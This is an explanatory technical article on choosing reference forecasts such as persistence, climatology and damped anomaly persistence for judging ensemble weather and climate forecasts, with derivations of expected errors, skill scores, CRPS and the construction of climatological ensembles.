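# Persistence, climatology and anomaly persistence as baselines for judging ensemble forecasts

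## What a reference forecast is and how skill is measured

A reference forecast, or baseline, is a simple forecast used to judge a more elaborate one. In weather and river forecasting, it is usually the latest observation repeated or the normal value for the time of year. Forecasters need a baseline because they cannot tell from the size of an error alone whether a forecast was good.

The website *Forecast verification*, which meteorologists maintain as a guide to scoring methods, works through ten days of temperature forecasts. The forecast was 2 degrees too warm on both day 2 (10 °C forecast, 8 °C observed) and day 4 (15 °C forecast, 13 °C observed). On day 2, forecasting the same temperature as the day before would have missed by 9 degrees, because day 1 was −1 °C, and forecasting the normal temperature for the time of year (14 °C in this example) would have missed by 6. On day 4, either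 rule would have missed by only 1 degree. The forecast was therefore useful on day 2, but on day 4 it was less accurate than repeating the previous day's temperature.

Accuracy is the agreement between forecast and outcome, and skill is accuracy relative to a baseline. Accuracy can rise without skill rising, because a run of settled weather makes every forecast more accurate, including the baseline.

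A case from 1884 made the distinction between accuracy and skill famous. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would occur in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how G. K. Gilbert pointed out two months after Finley published that answering "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Measured by percentage correct against that baseline, Finley's forecasts had negative skill despite their high accuracy. But 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts were correct, while random guessing at the same rate would have produced about two hits and always answering "no tornado" would have produced none. Whether his forecasts were skilful therefore depends on the choice of score as much as on the choice of baseline.

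### The baselines, computed for one date

A forecast's lead time is the time between issuing it and the moment or period it is for. Forecasters call lead times of roughly two to six weeks subseasonal. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts for the same time, read together as a probability distribution. Modellers produce ensembles because their observations of the starting state are incomplete and noisy. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, explains that in a chaotic system many model runs stay consistent with a single noisy observation, so even a perfect model could provide only probabilities.

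A climatology forecast is the average or the whole distribution of past values for the same place and time of year. The usual reference period is about 30 years (Jolliffe and Stephenson, *Forecast Verification*, 2012). An anomaly is the difference between a value and the climatological average for its place and date.

In an invented example, the sea off a temperate coast is at 13 °C on 1 May. The average for that date is 11 °C, so the anomaly is +2 °C. Someone wants a forecast for 1 August, when the average is 17 °C, and the sea turns out to be at 18 °C.

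| Baseline | Calculation | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple persistence | latest value, unchanged | 13 °C | 5 too cold |
| Climatology | average for 1 August | 17 °C | 1 too cold |
| Anomaly persistence | 17 + 2 | 19 °C | 1 too warm |
| Damped anomaly persistence | 17 + 0.37 × 2 | 17.7 °C | 0.3 too cold |

Simple persistence fails here because it forecasts the spring water temperature for summer. Anomaly persistence accounts for the seasonal change and assumes only that the excess warmth will last. The two forecasts always differ by the change in the climatological average between the issue date and the target date, which is 6 degrees in the example and almost zero overnight. In the ten-day temperature sample, the average is a constant 14 °C, so the two baselines are identical.

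Damped anomaly persistence shrinks the anomaly towards zero as lead time grows. The rate comes from the autocorrelation, the correlation between anomalies separated by a given time. The software package climpred, in its page *Reference Forecasts*, writes the damped anomaly as

$$v(t) = v(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

where $v(0)$ is today's anomaly, $t$ the lead time and $\alpha$ the rate of decay. The same page marks this baseline as not implemented, while simple persistence and climatology are each one command away, which may have something to do with how often people use them. The factor 0.37 in the table corresponds to a decay time of three months, and it has a real precedent. Barnston (2010) describes operational forecasts of sea-surface temperature outside the tropics that took the previous month's anomaly, damped it at exactly that rate and added it to the climatology of the target season.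 There the "simple" method was the forecast.

A single date cannot rank the baselines. Their average errors depend on the autocorrelation and on how fast the season is changing.

### The skill score

A skill score turns the comparison into one number. In Wheatcroft's notation,

$$SS = \frac{A_f - A_r}{A_p - A_r}$$

where $A_f$ is the score of the forecast, $A_r$ that of the reference and $A_p$ that of a perfect forecast. For error measures a perfect forecast scores zero, and the formula reduces to $1 - A_f/A_r$, the fraction of the baseline's error that the forecast removes. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 equals the baseline, and anything below 0 is worse than the baseline.

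The most common error measure for single-value forecasts is the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. For example, errors of 1 and 3 degrees give (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The mean squared error of the ten temperature forecasts is 10. Forecasting 14 °C every day would have given 50.8, so the skill score against climatology is 1 − 10/50.8, or 0.80.

Persistence cannot forecast day 1, because the sample has no earlier reading. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, says both forecasts must be verified against the same data, so day 1 is excluded. If each forecast is taken as issued the day before, the mean squared error over the remaining nine days is 7.1 for the forecasts, 27.7 for persistence and 31.4 for climatology. The skill score is 0.74 against persistence and 0.77 against climatology. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination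 as standards of reference*, reports general agreement that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, which here is persistence by a small margin.

Wheatcroft criticises skill scores on two grounds. First, noise in the starting observations often keeps the best achievable score below 1 by an unknown amount, so a score of 0.4 could mean a mediocre system or one close to the limit. Second, skill scores are biased in small samples. If two systems have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the true skill of one against the other is zero, but the expected skill score over $N$ forecasts is $1 - N/(N-2)$, which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred. He prefers to subtract one raw score from the other, which avoids this bias. Publishing the raw scores next to the skill score lets readers make either comparison.

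### Scores for probabilities

An ensemble gives probabilities, and the squared error of a single value ignores most of the information in them. The Brier score, used for yes-or-no events, is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

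The Brier score needs a baseline at least as much as "percent correct" does. If rain falls on 30% of days, a constant forecast of 30% has a long-run Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of Finley's cases, so a constant forecast of 1.8% would have scored 0.018. That score looks nearly perfect, but the forecast requires no knowledge of the weather on any particular day.

Seasonal and subseasonal forecasts often divide the outcome into ordered categories, such as colder than normal, near normal and warmer than normal. The ranked probability score takes running totals of the forecast probabilities from the lowest category upwards, does the same for the outcome, and sums the squared differences between them. Suppose a forecast gives the three categories 20%, 30% and 50%, and the season turns out warm. The forecast's running totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the outcome's are 0,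 0 and 1, and the score is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. Climatology, with a third in each category, scores 0.56. The ranked probability skill score, or RPSS, is 1 − 0.29/0.56, about 0.48. Because the score uses running totals, probability placed two categories away from the outcome worsens the score more than probability placed one category away.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does without categories. It is the Brier score for "the value will be at or below this threshold", integrated over all possible thresholds:

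$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value at or below $x$, and the indicator is 1 when $x$ is at least the outcome $y$ and 0 otherwise.

In the August sea example, suppose the outcome is 18 °C and the ensemble has three members, at 17, 18 and 20 °C. For any threshold between 17 and 18, one member in three lies below it but the outcome does not, so the squared error is 1/9 over a range of 1 degree. For any threshold between 18 and 20, two members in three lie below it and so does the outcome, so the squared error is again 1/9, this time over 2 degrees. The error is zero at all other thresholds, so the CRPS is 3/9, or 0.33 degrees. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial portfolios, uses an equivalent formula that is easier to compute. It takes the average distance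 from the members to the outcome, which is 1 degree here, and subtracts half the average distance between members, which is 0.67 degrees when each member's zero distance from itself is counted.

Anomaly persistence gave the single value 19 °C, which is a distribution with all its probability at one point. For every threshold between 18 and 19 °C, it gives a probability of 0 when the correct value is 1. This is an error of 1 across a range 1 degree wide, with no error elsewhere, so its CRPS is 1 degree. The CRPS of any single-valued forecast equals its absolute error, because the range always runs from the forecast to the outcome. CRPS can therefore compare a single-valued baseline with an ensemble, since both scores are in degrees and measure the same thing. The ensemble's skill score in this case is 1 − 0.33/1 = 0.67.

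Comparing an ensemble with a single-valued baseline is legitimate but not quite even. The single value has no spread, so part of the ensemble's advantage may come simply from representing uncertainty, whatever the quality of the model. A baseline with its own spread is a harder test for the ensemble.

The Brier score and CRPS are also strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probabilities she believes. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out this property in general form. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that if a score lacks it, a forecaster may do better by moving her stated forecast towards climatology, and the comparison with the baseline then measures her tactics for improving the score.

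### What makes a baseline fair

A baseline should take little effort and computing to produce. EUMeTrain describes the standard forecast as one that usually takes no effort or knowledge to prepare, like a figure from a climatological table. For a forecasting centre, this is also a practical requirement. In *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015) chose benchmarks that a European flood-forecasting system could calculate in near real time, so that staff could spot an unusually bad forecast at once. They left out simplified river models because running any model across the whole continent took too much computing.

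A reference forecast should also be reproducible. "Climatology" describes a single forecast only once the years, the stations and the width of the calendar window are stated, and two teams that choose these differently will report different skill for the same ensemble.

A reference forecast should also use no information from after the forecast date. The average of the ten outcomes in the temperature sample is 14.2 °C, and no other constant has a smaller mean squared error over those days, but nobody could have issued it before day 10. A baseline with such hindsight is too hard to beat. More often, developers make the opposite mistake and tune the forecasting system on the same data they later use to score it. Jolliffe and Stephenson call the resulting inflation "artificial skill".

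A model should have to beat such a baseline for two reasons. First, an ensemble requires spending on a computing centre and staff, and if last week's observation forecasts just as well, that spending adds nothing to what the archive already provided. Second, a good score may only reflect an easy target, as with Finley's quiet districts or a river in a dry summer. Pappenberger and colleagues call the high scores that come from too weak a benchmark "naïve skill". In their survey of 120 articles on ensemble river forecasting, 31% used climatology as the benchmark, 8% used persistence, 28% relied on visual comparison, and 19% compared methods with no explicit benchmark. Most evaluations that had a benchmark had just one, chosen arbitrarily.

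### Kinds of evidence

Claims about baselines rest on different kinds of evidence. Theory derives each baseline's error from assumptions such as a given autocorrelation. It can show which baseline must perform best under those assumptions, but not whether a particular ocean or river satisfies them. A statistical demonstration tests the scoring method by applying it to cases in which the true skill is known. Hamill and Juras (2006) examined three common measures in this way, including the Brier skill score. Such a demonstration can prove that a score can mislead, but not how often it has. A baseline comparison keeps the forecasts fixed and changes the reference, which shows how much of a reported skill score is due to the choice of reference.

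The remaining two kinds test actual forecasting systems. A hindcast is a forecast of a past date that uses only data that would have been available before that date. Usage varies, so readers have to check which meaning is intended. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that some authors reserve the word for predictions that also use later observations, as in cross-validation, where each year is predicted from all the others, while some apply it to any prediction of an event that is already over. Hindcasts can cover decades in a few weeks of computing, which is the only quick way to get a large sample of seasonal forecasts. Their weakness is that developers design the system after the outcomes have occurred, so knowledge of the test years can influence their choices even if those years aren't used directly to fit the model.

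A real-time forecast is issued before the event, so the outcome cannot have influenced the model or its developers. Jolliffe and Stephenson regard this as the ideal test. Forecasting the next day's temperature provides 365 test cases a year, but forecasting the next winter's provides only one. Forecasting centres keep replacing their models while the cases accumulate, so a long real-time record often covers several successive systems.

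## When each baseline wins in theory

The ranking of the baselines depends mostly on the correlation between today's anomaly and the anomaly on the target date, and on how much the climatological average changes between the two dates. A forecaster who knows both can calculate each baseline's expected squared error before running a model or scoring any forecasts.

### The expected errors

The value on the issue date is $c_0 + a_0$, where $c_0$ is the climatological average for that date and $a_0$ is the anomaly. The value on the target date is likewise $c_t + a_t$. If anomalies average zero, their mean square (the variance) is $s^2$ on both dates, and the correlation between $a_0$ and $a_t$ is $r$, then the product $a_0 a_t$ averages $rs^2$. The derivation requires no other assumptions, so the anomalies need not follow a bell curve.

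Climatology forecasts $c_t$ and misses by $a_t$, so its expected squared error is $s^2$ at every lead time.

Anomaly persistence forecasts $c_t + a_0$ and misses by $a_t - a_0$. The square of that is $a_t^2 + a_0^2 - 2a_0a_t$, which averages

$$s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2(1-r)s^2$$

The error is zero when the anomaly never changes ($r = 1$). When today's anomaly is uncorrelated with the anomaly on the target date ($r = 0$), the error is $2s^2$, twice that of climatology, because the variance of the forecast is added to the variance of the outcome.

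Damped anomaly persistence multiplies today's anomaly by some factor $k$ before adding it. The miss is $a_t - ka_0$, and its mean square is

$$(1 - 2kr + k^2)s^2 = (1-r^2)s^2 + (k-r)^2s^2$$

The last term vanishes when $k = r$, so the best multiplier is the autocorrelation itself, and the error is then $(1-r^2)s^2$. Any other multiplier adds $(k-r)^2s^2$ to the error. Climatology is the special case $k = 0$ and undamped anomaly persistence is $k = 1$, so neither can beat correct damping.

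Simple persistence forecasts $c_0 + a_0$. It misses by the change in the anomaly plus the change in the climatological average, and because anomalies average zero the two parts do not interact:

$$2(1-r)s^2 + (c_t - c_0)^2$$

Anomaly persistence removes only the last term. That term is squared, so it cannot be negative, and under these assumptions simple persistence can at best tie with anomaly persistence on average.

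The 2005–2007 text of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* uses "persistence" to mean only anomaly persistence, and treats climatology as the persistence of a zero anomaly. Readers of papers on seasonal forecasts should therefore check whether "persistence" refers to the full observed value or to its anomaly.

### Why the threshold is 0.5

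Anomaly persistence beats climatology when $2(1-r) < 1$, or $r > 0.5$. At $r = 0.5$, the anomaly on the target date is on average half of today's. Anomaly persistence overshoots that average by half of today's anomaly, and climatology undershoots it by the same amount, so the two forecasts are equally accurate.

The condition is stricter for simple persistence, which beats climatology only when $(c_t - c_0)^2 < (2r-1)s^2$. If anomalies have a standard deviation $s$ of 1 °C and a correlation $r$ of 0.8, climatology becomes the better forecast once the climatological average has changed by more than about 0.77 °C.

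In the previous section's sea-temperature example, climatology and anomaly persistence tied on the single date. Over many such years, with the same correlation of 0.37, the mean squared error would be $s^2$ for climatology, $1.26s^2$ for anomaly persistence and $0.86s^2$ for damped anomaly persistence.

If the anomalies are normally distributed, the threshold is the same for absolute errors as for squared errors. Each forecast's mean absolute error is then 0.80 times its root-mean-square error, so the forecasts rank in the same order. Ranking them by CRPS also gives this order, because the CRPS of a single-valued forecast equals its absolute error.

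Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, derive the damped forecast as a weighted average: $r$ times the latest value plus $1-r$ times the long-term mean. The two forms are the same when the mean is the same on the observation and forecast dates, because the average then keeps a fraction $r$ of the anomaly. For a correlation of 0.7, the forecast is 70% latest value and 30% mean, and its expected squared error is $0.51s^2$, compared with $0.6s^2$ for undamped persistence. Meteorologists often shorten "climatology and persistence" to CLIPER, a name that covers this mixture.

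### How the errors grow with lead time

Calculating the errors over time requires a rule for how fast $r$ falls. The simplest rule comes from a red-noise process, in which each step's anomaly is a fixed fraction $a$ of the previous one plus a random shock. The correlation after $n$ steps is then $a^n$. *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere* (Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, 1994) uses this process in place of the real atmosphere because everything about it can be calculated exactly. The red-noise atmosphere has no seasons, so simple and anomaly persistence are the same.

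Persistence beats climatology until the correlation halves, which takes $\ln 2/\ln(1/a)$ steps. This is 13.5 steps for $a = 0.95$, about 6.6 for $a = 0.9$, and 3.1 for $a = 0.8$. For $a = 0.3$ it is only 0.6 of a step, so persistence is already worse than climatology at the first forecast.

After that, the error of persistence keeps rising towards $2s^2$, the mean squared difference between two weather states picked at random. The user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) gives the same limit for root-mean-square error, as $\sqrt{2}$ times the variability of the anomalies, which is 41% larger than the error of climatology. A random draw from the climatological distribution has the same error as persistence at this limit, so a model that beats only persistence at long lead times may only be forecasting values near the average.

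Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm also split the persistence error into two parts. From a starting anomaly $a_0$, the outcome averages $ra_0$, so persistence overshoots by $(1-r)a_0$ on average. This systematic part contributes $(1-r)^2s^2$ to the squared error. Random shocks contribute the remaining $(1-r^2)s^2$, which is also the error of damped anomaly persistence. Damping therefore removes exactly the systematic part. When persistence and climatology tie, the systematic part is a quarter of the total.

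Anomaly persistence's overshoot grows with the starting anomaly, and so does the error of climatology, which misses the expected outcome by $ra_0$. Damped anomaly persistence has the same expected error from any start. With a correlation of 0.64 and anomalies with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the expected squared errors from a start 2 °C above normal are 2.23 for climatology, 1.11 for anomaly persistence and 0.59 for damped anomaly persistence. Over all starts they are 1, 0.72 and 0.59. A model whose error did not depend on the start would therefore look much better against climatology in a study that tested it only on starts from unusual conditions. In red noise, the correlation threshold of 0.5 holds for every non-zero starting anomaly.

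### A worked example

Suppose the standard deviation of the anomalies is 1 °C, their correlation from one month to the next is 0.8, and the climatological average rises by 1 °C a month, as in a mild spring. After two months the correlation is 0.8² = 0.64 and the average has risen by 2 °C. Anomaly persistence has an expected squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.72, damped anomaly persistence has 1 − 0.64² = 0.59, and simple persistence has 0.72 + 2² = 4.72. The table gives the errors in squared degrees for the first four months.

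| Lead time | Correlation | Simple persistence | Climatology | Anomaly persistence | Damped anomaly persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 months | 0.64 | 4.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 3 months | 0.51 | 9.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 4 months | 0.41 | 17.18 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.83 |

Simple persistence is worse than climatology after one month, and almost all of its later error comes from the seasonal rise. Anomaly persistence beats climatology for three months, though by only 2% in the third. Damping reduces its error only slightly at first, from 0.40 to 0.36. The benefit is much larger by month 4, when the damped forecast is 17% better than climatology and the undamped one is worse.

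Suppose a model has a squared error of 0.65 at two months. Its skill score is 86% against simple persistence, 35% against climatology, 10% against anomaly persistence and −10% against damped anomaly persistence. A developer could truthfully report a skill score of 86%, even though the model does worse than multiplying last month's anomaly by 0.64.

### Where the seasonal average barely moves

Anomaly persistence has little or no advantage over simple persistence when $c_t - c_0$ is near zero, as it is overnight or in a place with weak seasons. If the climatological average follows a smooth annual wave with a range of 12 °C, the squared seasonal change, averaged over all starting dates, is 4.8 at one month and 72 at six months. With a range of 1 °C, as in parts of the tropical ocean, it is 0.03 and 0.5. Simple persistence would then add only 0.03 to an anomaly error of 0.40 at one month, which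 is too little to justify computing a climatology.

The seasonal term also vanishes when the climatological average returns to its starting value by the target date. Persistence and anomaly persistence are therefore identical at a lead of exactly 12 months. They also agree when a forecast starts in early summer and targets an autumn date with the same average, although they differ greatly for target dates in between. Averaging results over all starting months hides this.

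Hourly data have a daily cycle, and the same term applies to it. Voyant and colleagues forecast air temperature and wind speed at Nancy, in eastern France, with and without first adjusting the series for its regular cycle. For temperature, the adjustment cut the root-mean-square error of persistence by 32% at the shortest horizon and by 50% at the longest, ten hours. For wind speed, which differs little there between day and night, the cuts were 14% and 21%. The adjusted forecast is effectively an anomaly persistence forecast, and as expected from the formula, its advantage is largest for the variable with the strong cycle, at a lead time long enough for the cycle to reach a different phase.

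Simple persistence can win only if the estimate of the seasonal change is badly wrong. Anomaly persistence uses the difference between two climatological averages, so an error that is the same on both dates cancels. For example, if every month has warmed by $b$ degrees since the reference period, climatology's squared error rises from $s^2$ to $s^2 + b^2$, but the squared error of undamped anomaly persistence does not change.

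Damping weakens this protection because it pulls the forecast towards the outdated average. This adds $(1-r)^2b^2$ to the mean squared error, where $b$ is the warming, while damping the anomalies themselves removes $(1-r)^2s^2$, where $s$ is their standard deviation. Undamped anomaly persistence therefore becomes the better baseline once the warming exceeds the standard deviation of the anomalies. That point is far off for monthly air temperature in middle latitudes, but less so for the tropical ocean, where anomalies are small.

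### Where variability differs between seasons

So far the anomalies have had the same variance on both dates. Let the standard deviation now be $s_0$ on the issue date and $s_t$ on the target date. The squared error of anomaly persistence becomes

$$s_t^2 + s_0^2 - 2rs_0s_t$$

and it beats climatology only when $r$ exceeds $s_0/(2s_t)$. A forecast from a variable season into a steady one is at a disadvantage. If anomalies are twice as large at the start as at the target, the threshold is 1, and anomaly persistence cannot beat climatology however strong the correlation. In the opposite direction, from anomalies half as large, the threshold drops to 0.25.

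The best multiplier also changes, from $r$ to $rs_t/s_0$. It can exceed 1, in which case the forecast amplifies today's anomaly instead of damping it. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and the target season has twice the standard deviation, the multiplier is 1.6. The mean squared error is still a fraction $1-r^2$ of the variance in the target season.

Multiplying the starting anomaly by $r$ alone can eliminate the forecast's advantage over climatology. When the starting season has twice the standard deviation of the target season, this forecast has the same expected error as climatology, whatever the value of $r$. With a correlation of 0.6, the correct multiplier is 0.3, which would reduce the expected error by 36% relative to climatology.

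The WMO standard, the *SVS*, calls damped persistence the optimal persistence forecast in the least-squares sense, and defines the damping factor as the correlation $r$ between the two periods. However, it excludes the method for seasonal forecasts outside the tropics because year-to-year variability there changes considerably from one season to the next. This objection is sound if the anomaly is multiplied by $r$ alone. Rescaling the anomaly as well, by the ratio of the two standard deviations, would resolve most of the problem, but it would require estimating two more numbers from a short record.

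The correlation also depends on the season. Van den Dool and Nap (1981), in *An explanation of persistence in monthly mean temperatures in the Netherlands*, compared the temperature anomalies of adjacent months at 15 Dutch stations, each with at least 50 years of records. At every station the correlation was high at the end of summer and the end of winter, and lower in other months. A single multiplier for the whole year is therefore too small after some months and too large after others.

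With damping, the added error is modest. If the true correlation were 0.5 in half of the months and 0.1 in the rest, a constant multiplier of 0.3 would add only $0.04s^2$ to the error. The error of undamped anomaly persistence would vary much more between months, matching climatology's in the first group and reaching nearly twice climatology's in the second.

### Squared error and correlation

Many studies report the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies instead of a squared error. Forecasters subtract the climatological average from both series because, as ECMWF points out, correlating the raw values can give misleadingly high figures, since both series are warmer in summer than in winter. At short lead times, this seasonal difference can raise the raw correlation for simple persistence even if the forecast contains no information about the weather.

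Multiplying every forecast anomaly by the same positive number does not change the forecast's correlation with the outcome. Damped and undamped anomaly persistence therefore both have correlation $r$, although at month 4 of the worked example the squared error is 0.83 with damping and 1.18 without. Damping the baseline makes no difference in a study that scores only by correlation, unless the multiplier varies by month or place. Pooling the cases then gives more weight to the anomalies that last, which changes the pooled correlation.

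The *SVS* splits the squared-error skill score against climatology into correlation, amplitude and bias terms. For any unbiased forecast with anomalies as large as the observed ones, the score is approximately twice the correlation minus 1, so such a forecast also needs a correlation of about 0.5 to beat climatology.

Such a model can lose to a baseline that contains less information. If the model's correlation with the outcome is 0.6 and its anomalies have full amplitude, its squared error is $0.8s^2$. Damped anomaly persistence with a correlation of 0.5 has a squared error of $0.75s^2$, so it wins. But if the model's developers multiply its forecast anomalies by 0.6, its error falls to $0.64s^2$ and the model wins. The first comparison tests the forecast as issued, and the second tests how much information the forecast contains about the outcome. Averaging a large ensemble often does part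 of this damping, because anomalies on which the members disagree cancel out.

### Anomalies that fade and return

In red noise, the correlation after two steps is the square of the correlation after one, and it keeps falling with time. Real anomalies can fade and come back, as some sea-ice anomalies do after several months. The solar wind is an extreme case. The same side of the Sun faces the Earth about every 27 days, so the conditions of 27 days ago can be a better forecast than those of last week.

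The error formulas still hold here, because each uses the correlation at the actual lead time and does not depend on what happened in between. But the habit of measuring the correlation at one month and assuming exponential decay from there fails. In an invented case, the correlation is 0.7 after one month, 0.2 after four and 0.6 after eight. Anomaly persistence has a squared error of $1.6s^2$ at four months and $0.8s^2$ at eight, so its error is larger than climatology's at four months and smaller again at eight. Damping with the measured correlation gives $0.96s^2$ and $0.64s^2$. Exponential damping from the first month's 0.7 does just as well at four months, but by month eight it has shrunk the anomaly to 6% of its original size, and its error is $0.93s^2$. A model with an error of $0.75s^2$ at eight months would have a skill score of 20% against exponential damping and −17% against damping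 with the measured correlation. The damping formula in climpred's documentation is the exponential one.

If the correlations depart from the red-noise pattern, values before the latest one also contain useful information. Voyant and colleagues give an example with correlations of 0.4 after one step and 0.3 after two, where red noise would have 0.16 after two. With very little measurement noise, the best forecast gives a weight of 0.33 to the latest value, 0.16 to the one before it and 0.51 to the mean. By the standard regression formula, including the earlier value lowers the squared error from $0.84s^2$ to about $0.82s^2$, a small gain for an extra term.

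The choice of averaging period matters more. For a 90-day target and a 15-day lead time, the *SVS* persists the mean anomaly of a 90-day period that ends 16 days before the target begins. Using periods of equal length keeps the variances comparable but includes older data. In the red noise of the worked example, the mean anomaly of the last three months has a correlation of 0.64 with the mean of the next three, while the latest month alone has a correlation of 0.71. With the best multiplier for each, the mean squared errors are 59% and 49% of the target's variance. The longer average could do better in a series where single months are noisy, so anyone building the baseline has to test both on past data.

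### Choosing the most accurate baseline

Murphy noted in 1992 that meteorologists had published the conditions under which climatology is more accurate than persistence, and the reverse, more than 30 years earlier. At about the same time, they had shown that a linear combination of the two is more accurate than either when $r$ is between 0 and 1. The combination is only as accurate as climatology when $r$ is 0, and only as accurate as persistence when $r$ is 1. Murphy was surprised that these results had so little effect on forecasters, who went on verifying their forecasts against climatology or persistence alone.

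Murphy's rule is to use the most accurate naive method as the baseline. If the choice is between climatology and anomaly persistence, this means switching from anomaly persistence to climatology at the lead time where the correlation falls below 0.5. If the combination of the two also counts as a naive method, it becomes the baseline at all lead times, and Murphy expected many published skill scores to fall as a result.

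By the error formulas, damping improves most on the better of climatology and anomaly persistence at $r = 0.5$, where it cuts the error from $s^2$ to $0.75s^2$. A skill score of 40% against the better single baseline then becomes 20%, and a score of 25% becomes zero. At $r = 0.9$ or $r = 0.2$, damping lowers the reference error by only about 5%, so the choice hardly matters. Leaving out the damped baseline therefore overstates a model's skill most at lead times near the point where anomaly persistence stops beating climatology. For slowly changing variables such as ocean temperature, those are often the lead times people care about.

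Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm quote an argument by van den Dool that supports keeping undamped persistence as a baseline. He regarded forecasting change as the essence of forecasting, and argued that only a forecast better than persistence has skill at it. Persistence always forecasts no change, so comparing a forecast with it tests this skill directly. At long lead times, however, climatology beats persistence just by forecasting a return to normal. The *SVS* therefore never recommends undamped persistence as a standard for scores that use squared error, because it is too easy to beat. It suggests damped persistence as an optional second reference, after climatology, for the temperature of the central equatorial Pacific.

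A more practical objection to damping is that it requires an estimate of $r$, while persistence needs only the latest measurement. Voyant and colleagues observe that persistence is often the only option where there is no measurement history. A short history can also give a poor estimate. If a forecaster fits the multiplier by least squares to $n$ independent past cases, the sampling error adds roughly $(1-r^2)s^2/n$ to the squared error, while perfect damping would reduce it by $(1-r)^2s^2$. Damping then helps on average only if $n$ exceeds $(1+r)/(1-r)$. This threshold is 9 cases for a correlation of 0.8, but 39 for a correlation of 0.95, which is more than the 30 years of a usual reference period. For very persistent anomalies, the undamped baseline is simpler and on average no worse.

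Measured errors don't always follow the theoretical ranking. On the Greek island of Tilos, Voyant and colleagues forecast the sunlight reaching a tilted surface from readings 15 minutes apart. At 15 minutes ahead, persistence had a root-mean-square error of 13.5% of the mean, compared with 19.3% for the CLIPER mixture. This could not happen if the mean, variance and correlation were constant and known. At 150 minutes, the errors were 117% for persistence and 26% for the mixture. A forecast would therefore look better than it was at 15 minutes if compared only with the mixture, and far more so at 150 minutes if compared only with persistence. Murphy's rule works in both cases if one chooses the most accurate method by measured error rather than by the formula.

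Solar forecasters have taken up his advice more explicitly than most. In *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019), Dazhi Yang rederived the relation between the three references and identified the autocorrelation at the forecast's lead time as the main guide to choosing among them. In *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019), he compared them in day-ahead forecasts for 32 sites over a year, noted that the field still had no agreed reference, and recommended the combination. He and 32 co-authors repeated the recommendation a year later in *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts*.

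The rule does not specify how complex a method can be and still count as naive. Voyant and colleagues would accept a slightly less accurate reference if it is much simpler, yet they recommend an average of several statistical methods. At Ajaccio, in Corsica, that average had an error about 2% lower than the CLIPER mixture. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, added the recent trend to persistence and climatology, but excluded anything that might count as knowledge of the physics.

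## How the baselines are built as ensembles

The error formulas treat each baseline as a single number. For a fair comparison with an ensemble, a baseline also needs a spread of possible outcomes around that number. For climatology, this spread comes directly from past years. For persistence and anomaly persistence, the forecaster has to estimate it from past changes in the variable.

### A climatological ensemble

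The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose the years, usually the last 20 or 30, or as many as the record holds.
2. In each year, take all the days within a window around the target's calendar date.
3. Leave out the year of the forecast under test, or use only earlier years.
4. Use the remaining values as ensemble members, or reduce them to a few percentiles.

In *An IMERG-Based Optimal Extended Probabilistic Climatology (EPC) as a Benchmark Ensemble Forecast*, Walz, Maranan and colleagues (2021) applied these steps to daily rainfall in the tropics and subtropics, using satellite estimates for 2001–2019. With $N$ years and $x$ days on either side of the date, the ensemble has $N(2x+1)$ members. They left out one of the 19 years at a time, so a window of 15 days on either side gave 18 × 31 = 558 members.

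Step 3 matters because a member that equals the outcome lowers the error. Let $D$ be the average distance between two independent draws from the climatological distribution. For $M$ independent members, none of them the outcome itself, the CRPS formula based on distances to the outcome and between members gives an expected score of

$$D - \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)D = \frac{D}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

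If one of the members is the outcome being forecast, the first term shrinks to $(1-1/M)D$ and the total to $\frac{D}{2}(1-1/M)$. An ensemble with one value from each of 30 years then scores 3% better than the true distribution instead of 3% worse.

The formula also accounts for nearly everything Walz and colleagues found when they varied the window. The last column below is the sum of an assumed score of 2.64 mm a day for the full distribution and the penalty for a finite number of members.

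| Days either side | Members | Measured CRPS (mm a day) | Expected from ensemble size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 2.78 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 90 | 2.68 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 198 | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 378 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 15 | 558 | 2.65 | 2.64 |
| 20 | 738 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

Wider windows apparently helped because they supplied more members, and averaged over the whole region, mixing in neighbouring dates cost almost nothing.

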